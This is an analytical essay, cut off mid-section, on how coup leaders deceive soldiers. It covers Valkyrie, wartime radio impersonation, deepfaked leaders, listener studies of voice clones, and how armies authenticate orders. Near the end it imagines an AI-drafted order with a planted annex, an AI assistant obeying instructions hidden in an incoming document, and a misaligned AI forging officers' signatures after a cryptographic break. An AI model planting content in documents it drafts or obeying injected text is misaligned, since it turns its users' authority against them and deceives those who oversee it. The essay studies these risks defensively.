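*SS Units Seize the Headquarters of the Conspiracy against Hitler*, from German History in Documents and Images, notes that the plan needed the cooperation of high-ranking officers who knew nothing of it. Most of the district headquarters took time to decode the messages. By the time they could read the announcement of Hitler's death, the radio was reporting that he was alive, and orders contradicting the conspirators' were arriving from his headquarters. Hitler had made Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, commander of the Replacement Army and forbidden anyone to follow Fromm's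 orders. Until five past nine, Stauffenberg kept assuring the districts that Hitler was dead. Officers in Vienna, Prague and Kassel carried out some of the conspirators' orders, but most commanders waited. They may have realized the story was false, or they may have wanted to know who was winning before they committed themselves.

In Paris, the conspirators held the local command. General Carl Heinrich von Stülpnagel ordered the detention of the SS and the Gestapo, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Carl Heinrich von Stülpnagel*. HistoryNet describes army trucks driving slowly up Avenue Foch at 9:30 p.m. while shock troops approached the SS quarters through the Bois de Boulogne. By then, the radio had been reporting Hitler's survival for more than four hours. The troops arrested the leading SS and security officials as planned, and preparations to shoot them were under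 way. But Stülpnagel failed to win over Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, the commander in the west. The arrests ended after Stauffenberg telephoned late in the evening to say that the attempt on Hitler had failed, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Hans-Otfried von Linstow*. The soldiers in Paris had carried out their part of the plan, and the operation ended because their superiors abandoned it.

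In Berlin, an order to fire on other Germans in uniform made Lieutenant Schlee suspicious. The guard at the Bendlerblock came from his company, and its officer, Lieutenant Arnds, told him that Olbricht expected the SS to arrive in trucks and wanted the guard to fight them at once. No one had objected to closing gates, but Schlee now suspected something terrible and drove straight back to find Remer.

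The staff officers in the Bendlerblock could hear radio broadcasts that contradicted what their superiors had told them. Olbricht and Stauffenberg said the broadcasts were propaganda. At about nine o'clock, Lieutenant Colonel Franz Herber and several colleagues demanded that Olbricht explain what was going on, and he could not give them a convincing answer. They collected weapons, and at about half past ten shooting broke out in the corridors. Herber's group overpowered the conspirators and freed Fromm. Heinemann examined the personnel files of Herber and two others, Bolko von der Heyde and Karl Pridun, and concluded that they were typical staff officers with no unusual commitment to Nazism. He leaves their motives open, and ambition, fear of ending up on the losing side, their oath, and anger that their own chiefs had not trusted them are all possible.

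Remer's men played little part in this. They were ten minutes' walk away, but the first of them didn't reach the courtyard until shortly before midnight, almost five hours after Remer had promised Hitler he would put down the coup. Fromm announced that a court martial had condemned Olbricht, Stauffenberg and two others, and had them shot by soldiers of the guard battalion, which had spent the early evening working for the conspirators. Fromm no longer had the authority to command the battalion, because Hitler had already cancelled his orders. Schlee, who picked the men, recorded the instruction as if it were a proper order.

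### Why the cover stories work

A soldier judges an order largely by whether it suits the situation he believes he is in. Stopping ministers in the street would be outrageous on an ordinary day, but might be a sensible precaution during a revolt. A cover story can therefore misrepresent the situation while describing the task accurately. Remer knew exactly where his companies were to stand and whom they were to stop.

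A military exercise is good cover for preparing a coup because it explains sudden alerts, loaded trucks and cancelled leave, and soldiers on exercise expect their superiors to withhold information. The exercise can even be invented afterwards, as with the coup attempt in Turkey on 15 July 2016. But an exercise gives soldiers no reason to arrest a real minister, so the cover story stops working once the coup begins.

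A story about a threat to the country can justify much more. It explains the haste, secrecy and use of force, and it makes anyone who objects look like part of the danger. After Turkey's failed coup of July 2016, many conscripts and cadets said they had gone out believing there was a terrorist threat, while others spoke of an exercise. But this story names an enemy, and troops may balk at the one it names. Schlee accepted talk of general unrest but balked when the enemy turned out to be the SS.

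Appeals to protect or avenge a leader exploit the loyalty that would otherwise make soldiers refuse. The forged order in Tokyo told guardsmen to "protect" the emperor, and the Valkyrie telex used Hitler's supposed murder to turn his own army against his party. Such appeals work better on more devoted soldiers, but only until the leader is found to be alive and able to speak. Hase's judgment of Remer was correct on both counts. Remer obeyed while he thought Hitler was dead or dying, and he changed sides within minutes of hearing Hitler's voice.

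Coup leaders don't have to tell everyone the same story. Hase spoke of an accident, Hagen remembered Remer telling him of an assassination attempt, Schlee heard that "something" had happened to Hitler, and Olbricht told Arnds that Hitler was dead. These versions circulated within a single battalion on the same afternoon. The officers could have noticed the discrepancies if they had compared what they had heard, but each had a task to carry out.

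### Did they really not know?

Soldiers who took part in a failed coup have a reason to claim they were deceived, so the Turkish conscripts and cadets might have said so even if it wasn't true. If most such claims are false, coups depend on willing accomplices much more than the cover stories suggest, and the refusal argument is stronger than it seems.

The Valkyrie conspirators wrote their false announcement in advance, for use on their own army, so this evidence does not depend on what soldiers later said in their own defence. The conspirators had no reason to prepare a lie for people who already knew the truth. Coup leaders in general also have a reason to keep the lower ranks ignorant, because every additional person who knows about a plot can betray it. If a false story is enough to get a company to a bridge, telling the soldiers the truth is a needless risk. This applies less to officers,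 some of whom have to know enough to direct the operation.

Unlike defendants who plead ignorance, Remer and Hagen may have exaggerated their doubts. They were writing for a government that was hanging people for their part in the plot, and the best thing an officer could say was that he had suspected it early. Their times do not quite agree. Hagen says he was with Goebbels at 5:25, but Remer says the briefing, which Hagen left early, ended at 5:32, with the companies still to be loaded. More seriously, Martin Bormann, the head of the party's central office, wrote in October 1944 that evidence at another general's trial showed Remer was at first inclined to carry out all his orders. According to that evidence, Remer went to Goebbels only after Hase allowed it, whereas Remer said Hase had forbidden it. An official replied that nobody had ever interrogated Remer, that the written reports were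 the only detailed material, and that the trials had confirmed the main points of Remer's story. Both letters appear in the same publication as Hagen's report.

Remer's troops set up the cordon in either version. If Bormann's information was correct, the deception worked better on Remer than he later admitted. If Remer told the truth, he suspected a coup for more than an hour but kept carrying out the plotters' orders, partly to avoid alerting them.

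To decide whether a soldier knew what he was taking part in, a court can look at what his orders told him to do and how he behaved once he learned the truth. Under the American "ordinary sense" test, a conscript who closed a road during what he believed was a terrorist alert has a good defense, and a stronger one if he went back to barracks as soon as he learned otherwise. His defense is much weaker if he fired on unarmed civilians, because a terrorist alert would not make that lawful. His rank matters too, since an officer who helped write the cover story can hardly claim to have believed it.

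## Can a machine pass for a commander by voice or video?

Major Remer turned against the Valkyrie conspirators after he recognised Hitler's voice on the telephone. In 1944 nobody could have manufactured that voice during a live call. Software can now copy a person's voice from a short recording, and similar programs can make a video of someone saying things he never said. Both kinds of fake are called deepfakes.

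Cloned voices are good enough to fool many listeners in a short message. As of early December 2026, though, there is no public record of a military unit moving on orders from a cloned voice or video of a commander. Perhaps nobody has seriously tried. A convincing voice may also matter less than it seems, because people sometimes obey callers they have never heard of and sometimes refuse callers they know well.

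### False controllers on the radio

In October 1943 the Royal Air Force began Operation Corona, in which human speakers impersonated German officers over the radio to counter the night fighters attacking its bombers. A night fighter pilot could see very little and relied on a controller on the ground to tell him by radio where the bombers were. Anyone with a powerful transmitter on the right frequency could also speak to him.

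Most of the false controllers were German Jews who had fled to Britain and spoke German without a foreign accent, according to Secret WW2 Learning Network's *Operation Corona*. The British had also listened to German radio traffic for so long that they knew the controllers' routines. SMU's *Operation Corona* lists orders the impostors gave pilots, such as to land immediately, go to a different patrol area, or follow a course away from the bombers. Real controllers routinely gave such orders, so a pilot had no reason to find them odd.

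Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret* describes how engineers at Rugby tuned their transmitter to the German frequency, using just enough power for a checking station to confirm the setting. They switched to high power only when the speakers at RAF Kingsdown, in Kent, were ready to talk.

On the first night, during a raid on the city of Kassel, the real German controller lost his temper and swore on the air. The British speaker told the pilots that the Englishman was now swearing, and the German replied that he himself was swearing, not the Englishman. Pilots who heard this knew that one of the two men was an impostor, but they couldn't tell which from the voices alone. By then the British speaker no longer needed them to believe him, because making a pilot hesitate over a genuine instruction helped the bombers nearly as much as getting him to follow a false one.

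Nobody knows how many bombers Corona saved. At Kassel the German controller worked out the target anyway, and the RAF lost 43 of its 569 aircraft, or 7.6 per cent. The effect of Window, the foil strips that bombers dropped to confuse German radar, was much clearer. The RAF lost only twelve aircraft, or 1.5 per cent, in the first Hamburg raid with Window, according to an air vice-marshal's talk in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). Sir Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, would not estimate how many bombers were saved even by all the electronic countermeasures combined. The best argument that Corona worked is that the RAF used it on every raid from 3 November.

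The Germans responded by replacing the male controllers on the radio with women. The British then brought in German speakers from the Women's Auxiliary Air Force. A change of voice protects pilots only until the other side finds a similar voice, which could take minutes with voice-cloning software.

### Presidents and officials

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian television channel's website. The fake Zelensky wore the president's familiar green shirt and announced that the army was "capitulating" and would "give up arms", as Gizmodo recounts. Another fake showed Vladimir Putin announcing peace. People shared both videos tens of thousands of times, but Ukrainian soldiers did not lay down their weapons.

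Ukrainian officials had warned the public two weeks before the Zelensky video to expect something like it. In the video, the head did not sit properly on the body and the voice was too deep. Zelensky was also free to respond, and he released a genuine video the same day rejecting surrender. Any one of these might have been enough to make the fake fail, so we can learn little from its failure about how a well-made one would do. Still, even if the fake had been perfect, an army would have had to give up a war because of a video on a website, when every unit could ask its own headquarters whether the order was real.

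The false Putin address of 5 June 2023 had a better channel, because hackers got it onto real radio and television stations in Russian regions near the Ukrainian border. A voice like Putin's announced that Ukrainian troops had invaded, declared martial law in three regions and a general mobilisation, and told residents to evacuate. The Kremlin's spokesman said that stations had been hacked. No report shows that any Russian unit acted on the address. To mobilise an army, headquarters have to send orders to particular units, and the hackers had forged only the speech.

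In 2025 someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, privately contacted senators, governors and business executives. Some of them heard a voice on the phone that sounded like hers. The messages did not come from her number. Some recipients became suspicious because the impostor asked questions about President Trump that Wiles could have answered herself, and asked one of them for a cash transfer. Others at first thought the messages were genuine.

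That June, someone posing as Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, used the messaging app Signal to approach at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voice messages for at least two of them. American officials said the attempt had failed. A recorded message suits an impostor because the recipient can't interrupt it with a question, but it also gives the recipient time to check with someone else.

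The Cipher Brief, a security news site, treats the Rubio case as an early move in a longer campaign. It recommends Taiwan's "222" rule, under which officials answer a deepfake within two hours, with two images and 200 words. Two hours is fast for a government correcting a rumour, but soldiers can carry out an order in less time. Remer's companies sealed off Berlin's government quarter within about an hour of his briefing.

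### Fakes aimed at soldiers

Most of the known fakes aimed at serving troops are attempts to steal money or wear down morale. *That's not a real soldier* (Shane, 2025) reported on a campaign to warn American troops and veterans about criminals who cheat them with fabricated faces and voices. Fraudsters also copy people in uniform. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, October 2026) described a case in which they impersonated a particular sheriff.

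Deepfakes aimed at soldiers in Ukraine are mainly meant to exhaust them, according to *Targeted Cognitive Effects Across the Narrative Kill Chain*, a blog post by Sensity, which sells deepfake detection. The fakes show exaggerated or invented crises, such as encirclements, to make soldiers lose confidence in their commanders and come to see surrender as normal. Their makers do not expect immediate disobedience. Unlike an attempt to get troops to occupy a bridge, this doesn't require anyone to accept a particular order.

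Viktor Taran, a columnist for the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform, advised soldiers in November 2026 to agree on a code word with each other. He also described a deception from that March that used no voice. Ukrainian institutions received letters that seemed to come from CERT-UA, the government team that deals with cyberattacks, offering a program to improve their security. The link led to an exact copy of the team's website, with a valid security certificate, and the program gave the attackers remote control of the computer. Taran lists government bodies, hospitals and companies among the recipients, but no military units. An attacker who controlled an officer's computer might be able to send orders from the officer's real account, and checking the sender's address would not reveal the deception.

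Two recent cases from the Russian army involve fakes sent up the chain of command. The Russian command reportedly dismissed a regiment commander for presenting AI-manipulated videos as evidence of advances that had never happened, according to NV's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026), which cites the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. In October, Rydman (2026), in *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn* (roughly, "AI scam spreads among Russian troops, soldiers are sent to a bloodbath"), relayed a Russian war blogger's complaint that distorted reports were giving commanders a false picture of the front. If the headline is right, fakes have already led to soldiers' deaths. But those soldiers were obeying genuine orders from commanders who had believed false reports, so nobody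 had to imitate a commander's voice.

The absence of a documented case is only weak evidence that the method fails. An army that had obeyed a faked general would have good reason to keep it quiet, and the technology has been cheap and convincing for only a few years. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, evidently takes the threat seriously. According to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026), he told a conference in August 2026 that his staff had been playing pranks on him with AI, and that anyone outside the inner circle "probably couldn't tell the difference".

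### What listeners can hear

An impostor's cloned voice must sound human, and it must sound like the person being impersonated. Researchers have studied both requirements.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2023 online experiment in which Kimberly Mai and colleagues played real and artificial speech in English and Mandarin to 529 people. The listeners spotted the fakes about 73 per cent of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped them only slightly. Listeners have mostly done worse in studies since then. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that people identified an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time. They took the clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80 per cent of the time.

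*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) used audio from scam calls, which is closer to a false order because the speaker wants something from the listener. Twenty-two listeners each judged 16 clips, and only 37.5 per cent of their answers were correct, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The exact figure is unreliable because the sample is small and individual scores ranged from 2 to 14. A separate measure showed that the listeners could barely distinguish the artificial voices from the human ones and leaned slightly towards answering "human".

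The largest recent experiment tested whether a voice clone sounds like the person it copies. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether the two recordings in a pair were of the same person. The voices belonged to 100 American public figures. When the two speakers were different people, the researchers matched them by sex, age bracket and broad accent group.

| Second recording in the pair | Answers of "same person" |
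|---|---|
| Another part of the same real recording | 91% |
| A different real recording of the same speaker | 69% |
| A clone of the same speaker | 59% |
| A clone of a different speaker | 27% |
| A real recording of a different speaker | 26% |

The clones scored only ten percentage points lower than real recordings. Listeners rejected the genuine speaker 31 per cent of the time when he had been recorded on another occasion, because a person's voice changes with mood, microphone and setting. A soldier who refused every order in a slightly unfamiliar voice would therefore refuse many real ones. In the last row, a stranger of the same sex, age and accent passed for the speaker about one time in four without any cloning, which may help explain how refugees in Kent could pass for German controllers.

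The two teams used different recordings and cloning software, so the gap between 59 per cent here and 80 per cent in the study by Barrington and colleagues does not mean that clones have got worse. In both studies the listeners knew they were taking a test. An officer answering the telephone is usually thinking about what the caller wants, so he may well accept more fakes than these volunteers did.

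A soldier might do better if he knew the real speaker well. In 78 per cent of the judgments in Tang and Groh's experiment, the listener could not name the person in the first recording. Earlier research that they review found that people match familiar voices, which they can recall from long-term memory, much more accurately than unfamiliar ones. Familiarity should protect a sergeant who hears his captain every day. It would do much less for a battalion commander who receives a call that seems to come from a general he has heard only in speeches, and a general has far more power than a captain to start a coup.

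Training people to recognise artificial voices has had little success. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech but made them no better at saying which voices were artificial. The researchers hope that longer, more specialised training could turn that sensitivity into correct answers. For now, an army that depended on its soldiers to hear the difference would be relying on a skill that most people don't have. A poor radio link would probably make this harder by removing some of the small differences that remain.

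Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that a voice clone can pass for a real voice. They did not find that clones sound more human than real voices, although other researchers had found that AI-generated faces can strike people as more human than photographs of real humans.

### An overdose by telephone

All these experiments test whether a listener believes the speaker is genuine. But a deceiver needs the listener to act, and the best evidence on whether people will comes from a hospital study that used no technology more advanced than a telephone.

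In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on 22 nurses in American hospitals. A man whose name the nurse did not know telephoned her on the ward and said he was a doctor. He told her to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, and said he would come soon to sign the order. The label gave the maximum daily dose as 10 milligrams. Hospital rules did not allow nurses to accept such an order by telephone, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give it, but an observer stopped each of them before she reached the patient. The capsules contained only a harmless sugar.

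The caller used a title, a confident manner and a plausible reason for haste, without imitating a voice the nurses knew. Later, about half of the nurses who obeyed said they had noticed that the dose was too high, so overlooking the label can't explain every case.

Hofling's team also described the situation to other nurses and students and asked what they would do. Ten of 12 nurses and all 21 students said they would not give the drug, but only one of the 22 nurses tested on the ward refused. The late-1970s survey of American paratroopers that Maurer revisits also collected predictions, and the hospital result is a good reason not to assume that soldiers would act as they predicted.

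Eleven years later, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a similar experiment with very different results. A real doctor on the hospital's staff phoned in an order for about three times the normal dose of Valium, a drug that nurses knew well. The nurses were free to talk to colleagues before they acted. Only two of 18 prepared the medicine as ordered.

These nurses had better reason to trust the caller than Hofling's nurses did, but they obeyed far less often. A perfect clone of the doctor's voice would presumably have persuaded no more of them than the doctor did. Knowing enough about Valium to see that the order was wrong helped the nurses, and so did being able to ask someone about it. Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, so we can't tell from their results which mattered more. Nurses may also have become more willing to question doctors by 1977.

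Soldiers lack an important check that Rank and Jacobson's nurses had. An overdose is wrong whoever orders it, and a nurse can read the safe dose on the box. A soldier told to close a bridge has nothing similar to consult. He can ask his comrades, but they may know no more than he does, as with Hara's fellow guardsmen in Tokyo. To learn anything useful, he has to reach someone with other information.

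### Which false order would succeed?

The channel probably matters more than the quality of the imitation. Corona's impostors spoke on the frequency where pilots expected to hear their controllers, while the makers of the Zelensky video had to persuade soldiers to take military orders from a website. Militaries also use codes and signatures that a cloned voice can't supply by itself. Impersonation is therefore easier where people are used to giving instructions informally, by private telephone or messaging app.

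An impostor's chance of success also depends on how many people he has to convince. If he calls ten officers separately, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of accepting the voice, the chance that all ten accept it is only about 11 per cent. One officer who doubts the call and telephones the others could ruin the plan. If the impostor calls only the officer who commands the other nine, his chance of convincing him is 80 per cent, and if he succeeds, the nine will hear the order from a superior they really know. Soldiers who know their commander's voice are therefore harder to fool by impersonating him, but more likely to obey an order he passes on after being deceived himself.

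Haste helps the impostor by leaving no time for that second telephone call. A NATO experiment in late 2025 offers some support for this. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, made a fake news video for an exercise with experienced military planners. The planners also had detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat, but under time pressure they ordered military action on the basis of the video, according to *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, by the company's Rauschenbach.

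The company has a product to sell, and it gives neither the number of participants nor the results of a comparison group that saw no fake. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* relies on the same post, so it doesn't independently confirm the account. Planners in an exercise may also act more boldly because nobody will die. But if the account is right, these planners made mistakes even though they already had the correct information, and a soldier at a roadblock would usually have much less information.

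An unusual request can expose an impostor even when the voice is convincing. The person impersonating Wiles sounded close to her but gave the deception away by what they asked for. An impostor who openly ordered troops to arrest a parliament would face the same difficulty. He would do better to give an order that a real commander might give on any day, as Corona's speakers did when they told pilots to land.

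## What does checking an order prove?

A caller who sounds exactly like a general may still fail to move any troops, because armies have other ways to check an order. Authentication means checking that a message comes from the claimed sender and that nobody has altered it. Good authentication defeats most impostors, but it does much less against an order that a real commander signed without understanding it or gave for a hidden purpose.

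### How armies check ordinary orders

The simplest method is challenge and reply. Two radio operators hold the same secret table of letters, which their army replaces at set times. One operator reads out a pair of letters, and the other looks them up and answers with the letter the table gives. Someone without the table has to guess, and would be right about once in 26 tries. The second operator can then challenge the first, in case he is the impostor. If the recipient has to keep radio silence, the sender can read out a code from the table with his message. He should use each code only once, or an eavesdropper could repeat it.

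A correct reply shows that the person on the radio has the table. Anyone who captures a copy can pass the challenge until the army replaces the table. The reply also doesn't depend on what the order says, so an operator who has passed the challenge can then say anything.

On an encrypted radio network, all the radios in a unit hold the same secret key, and a radio without the key can neither decrypt the traffic nor join in. To speak to pilots over such a network, the refugees who posed as German controllers in Operation Corona would have needed the key as well as a powerful transmitter and the right frequency. But because all the radios share the key, a correctly encrypted message shows only that the sender has the group's key, not who is speaking.

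Calling back is slower but gives the recipient more information. He hangs up and rings the supposed sender on a number he already had, not one the caller gave him. An impostor who has cloned a general's voice usually won't be the person who answers the general's telephone. The recipient can also ask about the order itself. Calling back requires a working line, which is why the rebels in Tokyo cut the palace telephones and Voigt had the Köpenick police hold up calls to Berlin.

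Written orders can carry a digital signature. American service members have the Common Access Card, an identity card with a chip, which they use with a PIN. The chip holds several certificates, electronic documents that link a person to a key. The Fort Campbell Courier, an army base's newspaper, described a plan in which one certificate is only for signing and another proves the holder's identity to computer systems.

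### How a digital signature works

A signature scheme uses two linked keys. The private key stays in the card's chip, while anyone may have the public key. To sign an order, the commander's computer reduces the text to a hash, a fixed-length number that changes completely if someone alters even a comma. The chip combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient's computer hashes the text it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash.

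RSA, one of the most common schemes, does this with remainders. In a toy version, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the hash of the order is 4.

1. **Signing:** the card raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
2. **Checking:** the recipient raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash.
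3. **Detecting a change:** if someone has altered the text so that its hash is now 5, the recipient still gets 4 from the signature, and the two numbers don't match.

A forger who knows that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the private key. He subtracts one from each factor and multiplies the results, 2 and 10, to get 20. He then looks for a number that, when multiplied by the 3 in the public key and divided by 20, leaves a remainder of 1. The private key is 7, because 3 times 7 is 21. RSA-2048 uses a 617-digit number instead of 33, and it is safe only as long as nobody can factor that number in practice.

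The recipient also needs to know whose public key he has. The certificate names the key's owner, and the recipient trusts it because a Defense Department office has signed it. Anyone who controlled that office's signing key could therefore issue a valid certificate in a general's name.

### Six questions about a signed order

| Question | What helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did someone use this commander's key? | The signature, if nobody can calculate the private key |
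| Did the commander use it himself? | Control of the card and PIN, and a callback |
| Is the text unaltered since the signing? | The signature |
| Is the order recent? | A trusted timestamp, and a search for later orders |
| Was it within his authority? | The law, regulations and a current list of appointments |
| Was its purpose lawful? | Knowledge of the situation from someone other than the sender |

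The mathematical check shows only whether someone used the key and whether the text has changed. It doesn't show that the key's owner approved the order. The forged order in Tokyo carried the murdered General Mori's genuine stamp. A card is harder to misuse than a stamp because a thief also needs the PIN, but someone could threaten the owner, or infect his computer with software that makes the card sign a text he never saw. The US Department of Defense (DoD) marks the card's signing certificate for "non-repudiation", which means the owner should not be able to deny a signature later. This helps to establish who is responsible, but it doesn't show who typed the PIN.

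A signature can also remain valid after the order no longer applies. If a commander signed an instruction to close a bridge for last year's exercise, the file would still pass the check today. A timestamp from a trusted service shows that the text existed by a certain time, and a recipient who sees last year's date will know that something is wrong. The recipient still has to find out whether the commander has cancelled the order.

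An officer can lose his authority before his signing certificate is cancelled. On the evening of 20 July 1944, Hitler took the Replacement Army away from General Fromm. If Fromm had had a signing card, his signatures would have remained valid until an administrator cancelled the certificate and every unit received the news. A digital signature on the Valkyrie telex would have correctly shown that Field Marshal von Witzleben had signed it, but units would have needed a list of appointments to see that he was not commander-in-chief.

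Neither the text of an order nor its signature can establish its purpose. General von Hase really was Major Remer's superior, he gave the order himself, and it was minutes old. If Hase had put it in writing and signed it digitally, Remer would have had one less reason to be uneasy.

### An order its commander has not read

Suppose a brigade commander receives a forty-page order drafted by an AI system at one in the morning. He reads the first two pages, which match what he wanted, then signs the order with his card and PIN. An annex on page 31 sends a company to hold the road outside the parliament. He has not seen the annex and would have struck it out if he had.

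The order passes every technical check at the company's end. The key is the commander's, he used it himself, the text is exactly what he signed, and the timestamp is five minutes old. Sending a company to guard a road is within his ordinary authority. A cautious captain calls brigade headquarters on a number he has used for years and asks whether the commander signed the order. The commander comes to the phone and truthfully says yes.

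If the order had come from a cloned voice, the same call would have exposed it, because the real commander would have said he gave no such order. A callback therefore works very well against impersonation but poorly when the commander has signed an order without reading it. It would work better if the captain read the sentence aloud and asked, "Do you want us outside the parliament?", because the commander would then hear it for the first time. Armies already ask subordinates to repeat orders back, mainly to catch misunderstandings. This habit could also expose a planted sentence, as long as the subordinate repeats the order to the commander himself and not to the software that drafted it.

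Computer scientists call someone in the commander's position a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program or person that someone else has led to misuse its authority. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that translates other programs. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user who had no right to change those records told the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user didn't need a stolen password, because the compiler used its own permission to carry out the request.

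The commander's signature likewise gives his authority to every sentence in the draft. Neither the AI system nor anyone who has tampered with it can order a company anywhere, but he can. Hara's company commander in Tokyo was also a confused deputy, because he put his real authority behind an order from murderers. An AI assistant that can send messages from an officer's account could become a confused deputy without any officer taking part, if it treated text in an incoming document as an instruction.

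Hardy's remedy was to make the program use only the permission that came with each request, rather than any other permission it had. A headquarters could similarly record who asked for each part of an order, so that a commander could see that nobody on his staff had asked for the annex. This would require reliable records of who drafted what, and the commander would have to check them, which he may not do if he has just signed forty pages after reading two.

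Better authentication could make this kind of order more dangerous. A valid signature usually does mean a genuine order, so soldiers who have learned to trust signatures will obey signed orders more quickly.

### Weaknesses in the mathematics

All of this assumes that a forger can't calculate the private key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which government cryptographers adopted to withstand future quantum computers.

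The US government already knew. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had told the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards, in a press release quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). These systems include the government's most sensitive classified and military networks (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day, the NSA and two other cybersecurity offices tried to reassure everyone else, writing in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that the discoveries do not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

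Outside experts have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. The NSA's guidance tells operators to look for several methods, including signatures based on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common alternative to RSA. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, notes that the list leaves out RSA and infers that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already required stronger curves, so the agency might have published the same list even without a new attack.

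The behaviour of browser makers supports Valsorda's view. Chrome will soon stop trusting P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, in certificates that vouch for other certificates, but will continue to trust RSA-2048 there (Garrett, 2026, *What do we do with keys?*). Chrome's developers would probably not treat the two differently if they thought them equally strong. But the head of Cloudflare, an internet company that received a briefing, has advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

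Which of these two readings is right matters for military signatures. DoD's *Intro of SHA256 Version of CAC*, a notice archived in 2016, lists RSA-2048 for the identity card's signing certificate. DoD plans to keep issuing RSA-2048 certificates on its unclassified and secret networks until the end of 2027, when it will require RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. Signatures made with these cards may be unaffected if the weakness is confined to elliptic curves, but if it extends to RSA, a forger with enough computing power might be able to sign as an officer without having the officer's card. Because the algorithms remain secret, outsiders can't tell whether the weakness extends that far.

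A break of that kind would mainly help someone with no accomplice inside the army, such as a distant conspirator or a misaligned AI, because the deception would then require only computation and sending messages. A callback would still expose the deception, because the officer would deny having signed the order.

The remedy is a new signature scheme. Stern (2026), in slides for a March conference, lists one, ML-DSA-87, as the standard in the NSA's current suite. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, while Matishak and Martin give 2031 as the deadline for digital signatures on the government's most important systems. A newer scheme is not necessarily stronger. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used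 an AI model to weaken HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though no working system relied on it.

Hurst explains that a computer that accepts the new certificates remains exposed for as long as it also accepts forged ones under the old scheme. An army that issues new cards is therefore safe only when its units also stop accepting the old signatures. From that day, a unit that still has the old equipment can't send a signed order that anyone will trust. Soghoian (2026) warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that rushing such a change can put important systems out of action.

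### What stricter checks would cost

False orders are presumably very rare, and this limits how strict a check can usefully be. Suppose an army receives one false order for every 10,000 genuine ones. Its check catches the false order 99 per cent of the time but also rejects one genuine order in a hundred, because a certificate has expired, a clock is wrong or someone has the wrong day's table. The check will then reject about 100 genuine orders for each false one it stops. An officer who sees a failed check will almost always be right to assume the order is genuine, and he'll get into the habit of overriding the check. Making the check reject fewer genuine orders may do more for security than making it harder to fool.

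An army also has to decide what soldiers should do when they can't complete a check. If they obey anyway, a conspirator can cut the telephone lines and still be obeyed. If they wait, an enemy can paralyse them by jamming their radios, and a unit under attack may lose men while it waits for its request for artillery to be confirmed. Soldiers may also remain suspicious after a successful check, as did the airmen at Atsugi who refused to believe in the surrender.

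These drawbacks are much smaller for the orders that matter most in a coup. Soldiers told to occupy a broadcasting station or close off a parliament are usually in a city at peace, with working telephones and nobody shooting at them. They could take ten minutes to check the order with someone through an independent channel, one that does not pass through whoever sent it. An army could require this for a short list of orders, such as any that direct troops against the country's own institutions, and exempt battlefield orders. It would also have to protect soldiers from punishment for delaying while they check.

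A short list is easy to evade, though. A conspirator could describe the parliament as a building under terrorist threat and the order as routine guard duty, and he could claim there was no time to call anyone.

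## Can an illegitimate operation be divided into orders that each look routine?

An army that requires soldiers to check certain orders will list the obvious ones, such as an order to surround a parliament. But a large operation also needs fuel, timetables, radar plots and reports, and nobody would list orders for those. If only someone who sees several of these tasks together could tell that the operation is illegitimate, each person can do his own part correctly without noticing.

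A coup leader can deceive soldiers with a cover story, but an operation divided into routine orders may not need one, because people doing a familiar job seldom ask for an explanation. The law also makes allowances for soldiers who follow such orders. An order to deliver fuel to an airfield, for example, would look lawful to a person of ordinary sense, however the aircraft were later used.

### How Operation Menu worked

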